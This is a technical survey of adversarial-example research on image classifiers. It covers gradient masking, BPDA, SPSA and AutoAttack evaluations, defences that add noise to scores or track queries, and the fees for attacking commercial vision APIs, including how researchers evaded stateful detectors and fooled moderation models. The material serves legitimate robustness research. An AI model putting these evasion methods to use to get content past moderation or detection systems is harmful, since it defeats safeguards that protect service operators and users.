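*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can obfuscate gradients. It may include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixels. It may behave randomly, so that a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next. Or it may pass the image through a very long computation, such as an optimization loop, in which the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

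High confidence alone can also hide a network's gradient. Multiplying the logit of the three-input classifier by 100 never changes a label, but at the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) it raises the logit to 120, and the probability of class A then falls short of 1 by about $10^{-52}$. A computer rounds this shortfall to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient, which is proportional to it, also becomes zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Projected gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss hardly worked until they divided the logits by a constant. Finite differences of the same loss would not have helped, because the computed probability is 1 at both of the points being compared. The attacker needs a different loss, such as the difference between logits.

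Suppose that a defence rounds each input to one decimal before the original classifier receives it. A tiny change to the first input then has no effect, so the derivative is zero, and so is a central difference with an interval of 0.01. With an interval of 0.1, the classifier receives 0.7 and 0.5, the losses are 0.220 and 0.313, and the estimated rate is −0.464, close to the true rate of −0.463 without the defence. The wider interval works because rounding makes the loss change in jumps, and the interval must be wide enough to include them.

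### SPSA against published defences

In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) used SPSA to attack defences whose gradients were unavailable or useless. SPSA estimates a gradient by moving every coordinate at once with random signs. They wanted a reliable test more than an efficient attack, so they took 8,192 samples for each estimate and up to 100 steps. An attack that ran all 100 steps took at least 819,200 queries. On an undefended ResNet-50, with pixel changes limited to 2 brightness levels out of 255, the attack reduced accuracy to 29% with 256 samples per estimate and to 0% with 8,192. NES did about as well.

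For two of the defences they needed only a better gradient attack.

| Defence | Data and limit | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Stronger attack | Accuracy that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | SPSA | 10% or less |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Denoising network | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | Projected gradient descent on the whole system | 0% |
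| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | Gradients over many random draws | 1% or less |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

Before classifying an image, PixelDefend purifies it by using a generative model to make it more like the training images. The gradient vanishes when backpropagated through this optimization, so the earlier attack transferred examples from the undefended network instead. SPSA treats the purifier and the classifier as a single function and doesn't need the derivative of either. The computation was so slow that Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images.

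The denoising network had won the 2017 contest on adversarial defences, and random resizing had come second. Attackers in that contest did not know which defence they faced. The denoiser is an ordinary differentiable network, so its gradient can be computed, but the earlier evaluation had computed gradients only for the classifier.

Adversarial training behaved as a defence with useful gradients should. SPSA did slightly worse against it than projected gradient descent, and there were only 0.2% of images on which SPSA succeeded and gradient descent failed.

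### Replacing the blocked derivative

Athalye and colleagues kept backpropagation and repaired it. Many defences first apply a function g that changes the image only slightly, such as compression, and then the classifier f. The attacker applies g as usual on the forward pass, but on the backward pass pretends that g did nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\,\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\,\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

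They call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. In the rounding example, an attacker rounds the input (0.63, 0.18, 0.41) to (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and uses the classifier's gradient there, (−0.463, 0.231, −0.116). For random defences, they averaged the gradients over several draws, which works because the gradient of an average loss is the average of the gradients.

When g changes the input a lot, the attacker has to find a smooth function that resembles it. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. On the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp. This reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the designers' own attack. With adversarial training added, accuracy fell from 80% under the designers' attack to 30%, which is lower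 than adversarial training achieves without the encoding. In the original evaluation, examples transferred from another network had reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack had reduced it only to 80%, which was a warning sign.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training. PixelDefend, one of the seven, kept 9% accuracy under BPDA and almost the same under SPSA. BPDA takes far less computation than SPSA, but the attacker has to understand the defence well enough to choose the approximation.

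One later defence hid its gradients on purpose. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed that each layer of a network keep its k largest outputs and set the rest to zero. A slight change to the image changes which outputs survive, so the loss is full of jumps. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, noticed that the evaluation had included transfer attacks but none that used the target's own scores or labels. They estimated the slope from 20,000 random changes with a standard deviation of 8/255, as large as the perturbation limit itself. The adversarially trained version fell from a claimed 50.0% accuracy to 0.16%. (Their printed formula averages gradients, while the text describes finite differences. Only differences would capture the jumps.)

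### The rule and its exception

Carlini and colleagues made this comparison part of their 2019 guidance. They recommend trying at least one gradient-free attack and one label-only attack on every new defence, and comparing the results with those of gradient attacks image by image. The gradient-free attacks should almost always do worse, and there should be very few images on which only they succeed. They include the label-only attack because a defence can disrupt the scores, for instance by thresholding them. Black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so a defence can easily pass a test that allows few queries.

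A defence that fails this test has masked its gradients, but one that passes may have defeated both kinds of attack without being robust. Carlini and colleagues say this happens most often with randomized models. If the loss for the same image varies by about 0.01 from run to run, a central difference with an interval of 0.01 has a typical error of 0.7, more than any of the rates in the three-input classifier. Averaging gradients over several runs avoids dividing this variation by a small interval. Carlini and colleagues also advise researchers who control the model to fix the random draw, to check that the attack works at all.

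Athalye and colleagues listed other signs of masking, such as a single gradient step that works better than many, random sampling that finds adversarial examples gradient-based attacks miss, or an attack that fails even when it may change the image without limit. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although defences that inject random noise can mask gradients without showing these signs.

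A defence can pass a check with SPSA and still be less robust than it appears. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) added unlabelled images to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their best network kept 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under projected gradient descent, and the two attacks reached similar losses on most images. The white-box attack was the stronger one, as expected when gradients are not masked, and they took this as evidence against masking. But a stronger white-box attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, reduced accuracy to 56.3%. Among the images where only this attack succeeded, they found some on which the result of ordinary gradient descent depended on its random starting point, a sign of masking on those images. The SPSA check had ruled out a large failure of the gradients, but the 61.1% figure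 was still almost five points too high.

### AutoAttack

Following such guidance takes judgement, and Croce and Hein observed that even papers which tried to follow it could get the evaluation wrong. Their answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that begin with large steps, halve the step size when progress stalls, and go back to the best point found so far. The first uses cross-entropy. The second uses a ratio of logit differences, which in its basic form is

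$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where y is the true class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the chicken picture with logits of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3, this is −1.2/1.9, or −0.63. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves it at −0.63, so large logits cannot flatten it. The third attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the label.

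The fourth attack is Square Attack, with 5,000 queries. It is included for cases where every gradient is misleading, because it doesn't use gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table gives the accuracy of five networks under some of these attacks.

| Network | No attack | Gradients, cross-entropy | Gradients, logit ratio | Square Attack | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
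| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Network with very large logits, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Randomized network, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 48.8% | 49.4% | 78.6% | 45.6% |
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On the network with very large logits, Square Attack did better than gradient attacks using cross-entropy, and gradient attacks using the logit ratio did better than both. On k-winners-take-all, Square Attack beat every gradient attack. The randomized network is the exception that Carlini and colleagues warned about. Square Attack removed less than four points of accuracy there, even though Croce and Hein averaged 20 runs of the network before accepting each square, while averaged gradients removed more than 30. In the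 last row, the gradient-free attack beat the gradient attacks by two points, which is mildly surprising because adversarial training on digits is a defence that has held up.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten percentage points. The 2019 network trained with unlabelled images had an accuracy of 56.0%, almost the same as under the strongest attack in its original evaluation.

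They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test, but it is not sufficient on its own. Against the k-winners-take-all network, AutoAttack left 18.5% accuracy, while the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for this defence left 0.16% under practically the same limit. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences by designing attacks for each, although most of these defences had already faced attacks meant to be adapted to them. They concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence.

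### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack has nevertheless become the usual benchmark. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard used it to score more than 120 defended models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) both use it to measure robustness.

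Gradient masking still occurs, including in networks that were not designed to resist attack. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) examines classifiers that read marks on ballots. One attack was allowed to change every pixel by the full brightness range, which should have reduced accuracy to zero, but a ResNet-20 still had 16% accuracy. The researchers traced the problem to the cross-entropy loss and refined their attack.

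*Keep It Real* (2025) uses the comparison to distinguish two kinds of compression defence. One kind resisted attacks that used gradients computed through the defence but failed badly against black-box attacks and BPDA. The other kind, compressors that reconstruct more realistic images, lost only a little accuracy under these attacks, and true gradients were the best or nearly the best attack on them. These results are better evidence of robustness than the first kind's high score against a single attack.

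Other evaluations use the test less carefully. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for HopSkipJump, and treats their similarity to the results of gradient attacks as a sign of genuine robustness. But it stopped Square Attack at 5,000 queries and HopSkipJump at 3,000. Reducing bit depth is also a form of rounding, which Athalye and colleagues had overcome in 2018, so it would not be surprising if weak versions of both kinds of attack gave similar results.

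The review *Auto-ART* (2026) describes reliable evaluation as still contested. It cites evidence that TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also cites work showing that faulty gradients and the use of a single random purification had inflated the reported robustness of defences that purify images with diffusion models.

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could design the attacks, by giving language models the code of 51 published defences to break. The most successful on this set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 defences to run in the required form, made 22 of them differentiable, and cut the accuracy of 11 to less than half. Several attempts failed because the gradient existed but was useless. In one, the model had given a step that blocked the gradient a made-up derivative that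 returned the sum of the pixels. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences that had been rewritten as clean exercises. Both models date from before the spring of 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

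## Defences that degrade or watch the queries (2019 to 2026)

Some defenders leave the model unchanged and interfere with what an attacker can learn by querying it. They add noise to the scores, distort them, or refuse to answer when a series of queries looks like an attack. The adversarial examples remain, so an attacker who has the parameters can find them as before, and examples made on another model still transfer. This is deliberate gradient masking, aimed at attackers who have to estimate the gradient, and at best it raises the number of queries they need.

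### Repeats and wider intervals

Suppose that a service adds independent noise with standard deviation s to every loss an attacker measures. The two errors in a central difference combine to √2 s, and dividing by 2h gives the slope an error with standard deviation

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,h}.$$

Averaging m repeats divides the typical error by √m. With s = 0.01 and h = 0.001, the typical error of a single estimate is 7.1. If the true slope is 0.5, the attacker needs 200 repeats, or 400 queries, to make the error as small as the slope. With h = 0.02, a single pair of queries gives an error of 0.35, which is smaller than the slope. Widening the interval takes no extra queries, but it increases the truncation error.

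Repeating a query doesn't help the attacker if the noise is fixed for each input. A defender can compute the noise from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same answer. Rounding has a similar effect, and repeating the queries to the three-input classifier when it rounded its probabilities would only have given the same wrong slopes. But a slightly different image has a different error, so the attacker can still average over several nearby images or widen the finite-difference interval.

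An attacker who uses random directions already averages over different images. Let r be the variance of the noise in one measured slope, divided by the squared length of the gradient. For a linear loss and far fewer directions than coordinates, measuring k directions m times each gives a squared cosine with the true gradient of about

$$\frac{k}{d\,(1 + r/m)}.$$

Using the same queries for mk different directions gives mk/(d(1 + r)), which is always larger when m is above 1. This attacker therefore does better by trying new directions than by repeating old ones, and needs 1 + r times as many directions as it would without noise. Repeats are more useful to a search such as Square Attack, which must decide whether a particular change helped.

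### Noise in the scores

Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, added Gaussian noise to each probability that the model returns. The NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues succeeded on all 100 ImageNet images without noise, on 73% with noise of standard deviation 0.01, and on 2% with noise of standard deviation 0.1.

Larger noise also changes labels. If the top class leads another by a gap δ, the noise reverses their order with probability Φ(−δ/(√2 s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.1, this almost never happens at s = 0.01 but happens 24% of the time at s = 0.1. (The published formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes the risk look much smaller.)

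ZOO was easier to stop than NES, and noise of about 0.001 was enough. ZOO moves one pixel at a time by 0.0001, which hardly changes the scores, while NES moves every pixel at once. ZOO still failed when Khan and colleagues let the attacker average up to 100 repeats and run for twice as many iterations. The formula predicts this for an attacker who keeps ZOO's interval of 0.0001. With s = 0.001, the error is about 7, and 100 repeats reduce it only to 0.7, which is larger than the slope along most single pixels. An interval of 0.01 would have made the error a hundred times smaller without any repeats, but their adapted attackers did not use a wider interval.

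The noise also biases the attacker's loss, because the average logarithm of a noisy probability differs from the logarithm of the true one. If a class has a probability of 0.001 and s is 0.01, the returned value is negative 46% of the time, so it has no logarithm. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm reduces both problems. A white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging a few samples.

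### Noise in the image

A service can instead add noise to each image before classifying it. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested this against eight attacks and reported that a small amount neutralised most of them. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, objected that such results overestimate the protection that small noise gives, because an attacker who knows about it can widen the finite-difference interval.

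Qin and colleagues showed that the defence depends on the ratio of the defender's noise to the attacker's interval, h. If the loss is nearly linear, noise with standard deviation σ per pixel changes it by about σ times the length of the gradient. A forward difference along a Gaussian direction then has an error of about √2 σ/h times that length, and the slope is typically about as large as the length. The relative error is therefore about √2 σ/h, whatever the network's gradient. With σ = 0.01 and h = 0.001, the error is about 14 times the slope, and the attacker needs about 200 times as many directions as without noise. With h = 0.01, three times as many are enough. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when σ and h were both 0.01.

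The attacker can't keep widening the interval, because the attack starts to fail more often. On ImageNet, raising the interval from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%. A defender would therefore like to add too much noise for even the widest useful interval to overcome, but the noise also makes the classifier less accurate. Qin and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by training the network a little longer on noisy images.

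They also tested repeating queries, with noise of 0.02 and, for NES, a narrow interval of 0.001. On ImageNet, NES failed on 76.2% of images within 10,000 queries. Sending each query ten times within the same budget raised the failure rate to 78.1%, and a budget ten times as large lowered it only to 69.1%. On CIFAR-10, repeats within the same budget helped NES slightly. Repeats helped Square Attack much more, cutting its failure rate on ImageNet from 35.3% to 17.1%.

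The next table gives success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The attackers tuned both the interval and the number of repeats.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | NES | Bandit | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 | 73.0% | 75.5% | 46.4% | 89.9% |
| Noise of 0.05, extra training on noisy images | 71.2% | 57.9% | 39.7% | 85.4% |
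| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 27.6% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial training and noise of 0.05 | 58.2% | 13.6% | 19.0% | 61.4% |

Noise alone hardly protected this network against Square Attack, whose changes are much larger than the noise. The best protection came from adding noise to a network that was already somewhat robust, but this combination lowered accuracy by almost 17 points.

In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) moved the noise into the network's intermediate layers. They report that this hinders both score-based and label-only attacks with little loss of accuracy.

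### Scores that mislead

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, July 2026) proposed randomising the scores without ever changing the label. For each query, the service multiplies all the logits by one random positive factor. In the earlier example with cat, chicken and dog, the probability of chicken is 0.69 without the defence. A factor of 0.5 lowers it to 0.52, and a factor of 5 raises it to 0.997. Chicken remains the top label in both cases, but an attacker who compares the scores from two queries mostly sees the change in the factor.

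Dashtbani and colleagues compared the method with earlier defences on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, again with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The attackers in this comparison did not adapt to the defences.

| Defence | Accuracy lost | NES | Bandit | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.3% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Noise of 0.02 in the image | 2.1 points | 83.8% | 53.3% | 75.5% |
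| Noise in an intermediate layer | 0.2 points | 79.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| Random factor from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 57.8% | 54.2% | 59.6% |
| Random factor from 0.5 to 1,000 | 0 | 56.9% | 27.5% | 48.5% |

With the widest range of factors, Square Attack needed an average of only 14 queries when it succeeded. On most of those images, the random stripes at the start or the first few squares were probably enough to fool the model, and scrambling the feedback can't prevent that.

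The defence harms customers by making the confidence scores less reliable. On a CIFAR-10 network, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with factors up to 10, and to 4.5% with factors up to 1,000. This matters when people act on the scores, as in medical use.

Repeating each query weakens the defence only slowly. With factors up to 10, Square Attack succeeded on 40% of CIFAR-10 images using one query per candidate, 55% using ten and 74% using a hundred. So many repeats are needed because the factor varies by about half its average. By calculation, detecting a 1% change in the gap between two logits takes roughly 5,500 repeats of each query.

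However, an attacker who sees every class score may not need to repeat queries. The random factor multiplies all differences between logits equally, so it cancels in a ratio of two differences, such as the one in AutoAttack. The adaptive attacker that Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaged repeated answers, so their results don't show how well the defence resists an attack that uses such a ratio. Very large factors would still hinder this attack, because the smaller probabilities would round to zero.

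Dashtbani and colleagues also attacked AAA, a deterministic defence from 2022. AAA reshapes the loss an attacker computes into a wave, so that its slope points the wrong way in places. Reversing direction whenever progress stalled raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA from 45.8% to 81.4%.

Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues proposed gradient confusion in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (October 2026). This defence is also deterministic. The service can compute the true gradient, so for each query it looks for false probabilities, close to the real ones, that would lead an attacker's estimate away from that gradient. It always keeps the top label. The search makes each answer take about 15% longer.

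With a cap of 1,000 queries, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 47.3% under random logit scaling and 43.4% under AAA. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, it cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%. The defence also distorts the scores heavily. On ImageNet, the absolute changes in the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling and 0.11 for noise in the image. A total of 0.58 means that 0.29 of the probability moves from some classes to others, which is enough to lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.61.

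Javeri and colleagues attribute the result to the angle between the false gradient and the true one, but that angle averaged only 25 to 28 degrees over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. Under a Euclidean limit, a step 28 degrees off the gradient still has 88% of the effect of a step along it, and NES succeeds with estimates more than 89 degrees off. Something else must explain part of the protection, perhaps scores that jump irregularly from one image to the next.

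The adaptive tests were also weak. On ViT-B/16, the ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images, compared with 24.0% when it averaged ten repeats and 30.1% when it reversed direction after stalling. Averaging added no information because the defence is deterministic and gives the same answer each time, and the reversal strategy was designed for AAA. Nobody has yet reported an attack designed for gradient confusion itself, the kind of test that broke the thirteen defences Tramèr and colleagues examined.

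Random logit scaling and gradient confusion both return the true label, so an attacker can ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that their defence then does little more than push the attacker towards a method that takes more queries.

### Keeping a record of the queries

Finite differences are easy to spot in a record of queries because they involve many almost identical images. A central difference along one coordinate requires two images that differ in a single number. NES uses 50 images that differ from each other by about 0.001 per pixel. Customers rarely submit the same photograph dozens of times with invisible changes.

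Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built the first defence on this observation. The service stores each account's recent queries, measures the average distance from a new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among them, and cancels the account if that distance is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if someone submitted them in random order. For plain pixel distance, the threshold was 5.07, while the noisy copies in a label-only NES attack were about 0.03 apart.

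The system detected unmodified attacks at its maximum rate. The label-only NES attack set off 6,377 alarms in 325,200 queries, and the Boundary Attack set off 288 in 14,720. Both averaged about one alarm every 51 queries, the most possible for a system that needs 50 stored images to compare with and clears its store after each alarm.

An attacker can disguise the queries, for example by changing the brightness of each one. To counter this, Chen, Carlini and Wagner compared images using a neural network that turns each one into 256 numbers, which are similar for altered copies of the same picture. Against strong brightness changes, this raised the average number of alarms per successful attack from 60 to 481. The best disguise they found used a second neural network, trained to alter the images. The attack then succeeded 76% of the time and set off an average of 97 alarms, so the attacker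 would need about 97 accounts.

The defence is weaker when accounts are easier to open. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) designed Blacklight to counter attackers with many accounts. It compares queries from all customers in one shared store. For each image, it reduces the precision of the pixels, converts many overlapping segments into short codes, and keeps a small selection of the codes as a fingerprint. Two nearly identical images share most of their codes. The codes come from one-way hash functions, so an attacker can't work backwards from them to design an image that avoids a match. Blacklight rejects matching queries instead of banning accounts.

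Li and colleagues reported that Blacklight usually detected an attack after two to six queries and reduced the success rate to zero. They also tested it against hypothetical attackers who learned the exact gradient from every query. Blacklight detected all of the attackers using Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those using projected gradient descent, because the successive steps of an attack resemble each other.

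### Attacks that avoid the alarm

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) adapted six attacks to four defences of this type. A rejected query reveals something about which images the defence treats as similar, and the adapted attacks used this to keep later queries further apart. The table gives results against Blacklight for 100 ImageNet images, with a cap of 100,000 queries.

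| Attack | Success, unmodified | Success, adapted | Average queries when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, targeted | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| HopSkipJump, targeted | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 0% | 38% | 4,262 |

Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries against an undefended network, and the adapted NES attack needed about as many against Blacklight, although the networks and image sizes differ. Blacklight therefore seems to have added little to the attacker's work. Keeping the queries further apart makes the estimated slopes less accurate, but NES can still work with large errors.

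Feng and colleagues hardly needed to adapt their attacks to beat the account-banning defence. On CIFAR-10, NES succeeded on every image with an average of 18 accounts, and Square Attack succeeded on 98% with two. HopSkipJump needed 21. Each account lasts for about 50 queries, so attacks that take fewer queries need fewer accounts, which is why these numbers are far below the earlier estimate of 97. When Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter, their attacks needed more queries but still succeeded, with fees of $1 to $18.

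A stricter threshold also rejects more legitimate users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of a security camera, which submits a long series of nearly identical stills. A service with a million daily queries would raise a thousand false alarms a day even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a new query with only one old query at a time causes false alarms and lets attackers avoid detection by keeping each pair just far enough apart. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) examines the trade-off between detection and false alarms. It also points out that checking new queries for similarity to stored ones can catch attackers who train a substitute model, because they generate new queries by slightly changing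 old ones.

An alternative, boundary detection, flags accounts that send many images for which the model's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal. Most queries in label-only attacks are images of this kind, and the method does not require them to look alike.

Any such record must contain information about customers' images. Chen, Carlini and Wagner warn that keeping queries longer than necessary creates privacy risks, which is one reason they stored 256 numbers per image instead of the image. But deleting queries sooner helps a patient attacker, who can wait for the record to expire. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, an attack that would set off 97 alarms takes more than a year to complete unnoticed. If a privacy rule required deletion after one hour, the same attack would take about four days.

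## What attacks on deployed systems cost (2016 to 2026)

A company that sells image classification decides which scores to return and can replace its model without notice. It also charges for every query, so researchers who attack its service tend to test fewer images than they would on a model they control.

### Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

In 2016, Liu and colleagues fooled Clarifai's general classifier with images made using public neural networks. Bhagoji and colleagues later used queries to attack two models that Clarifai sold for moderating uploads. One detects "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, and the other sorts images into categories such as "drug" and "safe". Clarifai returned a score for every category, so Bhagoji and colleagues could use the random grouping they had tested on digits.

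On the NSFW model, the attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), with about 200 queries and a minute of waiting per image. The researchers had picked the images themselves. A model with two categories is also easier to attack than one with 1,000, because any error produces the label the attacker wants. Against the other model, they began with a photograph of a white drug and a syringe, which the model labelled "drug" with confidence 1.0. After 197 queries, and with no pixel changed by more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps, the model labelled it "safe" with confidence 0.67.

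Google Cloud Vision returns at most ten labels per image, from a list of thousands that Google does not publish. Ilyas and colleagues attacked it with their method for models that return only the top scores. They began with a photograph of a dog, the target class, and ended with an image that looks like a photograph of skiers. The service labelled this image "dog" with a score of 91%, though it also returned "snow" at 84%. The limit on the change to each pixel was 0.1, twice the limit in their laboratory tests. They reported this attack for only one image.

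In *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019) estimated that the skier image had taken about 170 gradient estimates and 20,000 queries. They then attacked the same photograph with PRISM. PRISM also moves from an image of the target class towards the original, but it follows the average gradient of about ten public ImageNet models, so it uses queries only to check its progress. It changed the label to "Canidae", the dog family, with about 500 queries on average.

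Google had since retrained its service, and by March 2019 the skier image that Ilyas and colleagues had published no longer fooled it. PRISM succeeded with about 400 queries and a pixel limit of 0.05 in January 2019, but in May it took 500 queries even with a looser limit of 0.1. An attacker who wants to keep using an adversarial image should therefore expect to make more queries to recreate it.

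Guo and colleagues ran the largest of these tests on Google's service, using SimBA on 50 random images. They counted an attack as successful if it removed all three of the original top labels, and used the highest remaining score among those three as the loss. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of the images within 5,000 queries. The Boundary Attack, which ignores the scores, succeeded on 25% when restricted to smooth patterns. In one example, "weapon" and "gun" replaced the labels for a camera lens.

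### From queries to money

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues quoted a Clarifai price of at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after a customer's first 2,500. At that price, a full central-difference gradient for a 299 × 299 colour image costs $1,287, and an attack that uses 100 such gradients costs about $129,000. The table applies the same price to attacks from across the literature. Guo and colleagues reported that Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries in 2019. Using that price would lower every cost in the table by 37.5%.

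| Access | Attack | Queries per image | Cost | Success | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Carlini and Wagner | None | – | 100% | Untargeted, Inception v3, average Euclidean change 0.37 |
| All scores | ZOO | At most 384,000 | Up to $922 | 88.9% | Untargeted, Inception v3, average Euclidean change 1.20 |
| All scores | NES | Median 11,550 | $28 | 99.2% | Targeted, Inception v3, pixel limit 0.05 |
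| All scores | Square Attack | Median 24 | $0.06 | 99.7% | Untargeted, Inception v3, pixel limit 0.05 |
| Top score | NES, from a photograph of the target class | Median 49,624 | $119 | 93.6% | Targeted, Inception v3, pixel limit 0.05 |
| Label only | NES, with noisy copies | Median 2.7 million | $6,480 | 90% | Targeted, Inception v3, pixel limit 0.05, 100 images |
| Label only | RayS | 328 | $0.79 | About half | Untargeted, ResNet-50, pixel limit 0.03 |
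| No feedback | Transfer from four networks | None | – | 11–46% | Targeted, ImageNet networks, larger changes |
| All scores | Finite differences on groups of pixels | About 200 | $0.48 | 95.2% | Clarifai's NSFW model, 21 chosen images |
| Top scores | NES, from a photograph of the target class | About 20,000 (estimate) | $48 | One image | Targeted, Google Cloud Vision, pixel limit 0.1 |
| Top scores and public models | PRISM | About 500 | $1.20 | The same image | Targeted, Google Cloud Vision, pixel limit 0.1 |
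| Top scores | SimBA | At most 5,000 | Up to $12 | About 70% | Google Cloud Vision, 50 images, top three labels removed |

On Inception v3 with a pixel limit of 0.05, attacking one image costs from 6 cents to $6,480. Square Attack and NES both use all the scores, but their median costs differ by a factor of about 480, mostly because any wrong label counts as success for Square Attack. Fees are therefore an obstacle to an attacker who needs a particular label from a service that returns no scores, but they hardly matter to one who only wants to get an image past a filter.

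Juuti and colleagues did the same calculation in 2019 and got $0.60 for their attack on Google's service and $26 for the earlier one. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, $0.60 pays for 400 queries and $26 for about 17,300, somewhat fewer than the rounded counts they give elsewhere.

### Waiting times and substitute models

A query to a remote service also takes time. Bhagoji and colleagues ran an attack with 7,680 queries on a small CIFAR-10 image in 4.2 seconds on their own graphics processor, whereas Clarifai took about a minute to answer 200 queries. At Clarifai's pace, the median targeted attack in the table would take about an hour with all the scores, four hours with only the top score and nine days with only the label. An attacker with several accounts can shorten this only if the method allows queries to be sent in parallel. With NES, the attacker can send all 50 queries for a gradient estimate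 at once, but with SimBA, the attacker needs the answer to each query before choosing the next step.

A substitute model reduces the number of queries per image but may be expensive to obtain. Copying a large model takes far more queries than the few thousand that Papernot and colleagues needed for digits. Suya and colleagues cite a method that uses at least 4 million queries on CIFAR-10 models, which would cost $9,600 at Clarifai's price. An attacker who would otherwise spend $28 per image would recover the $9,600 after about 350 images, but only if the copy made further queries unnecessary.

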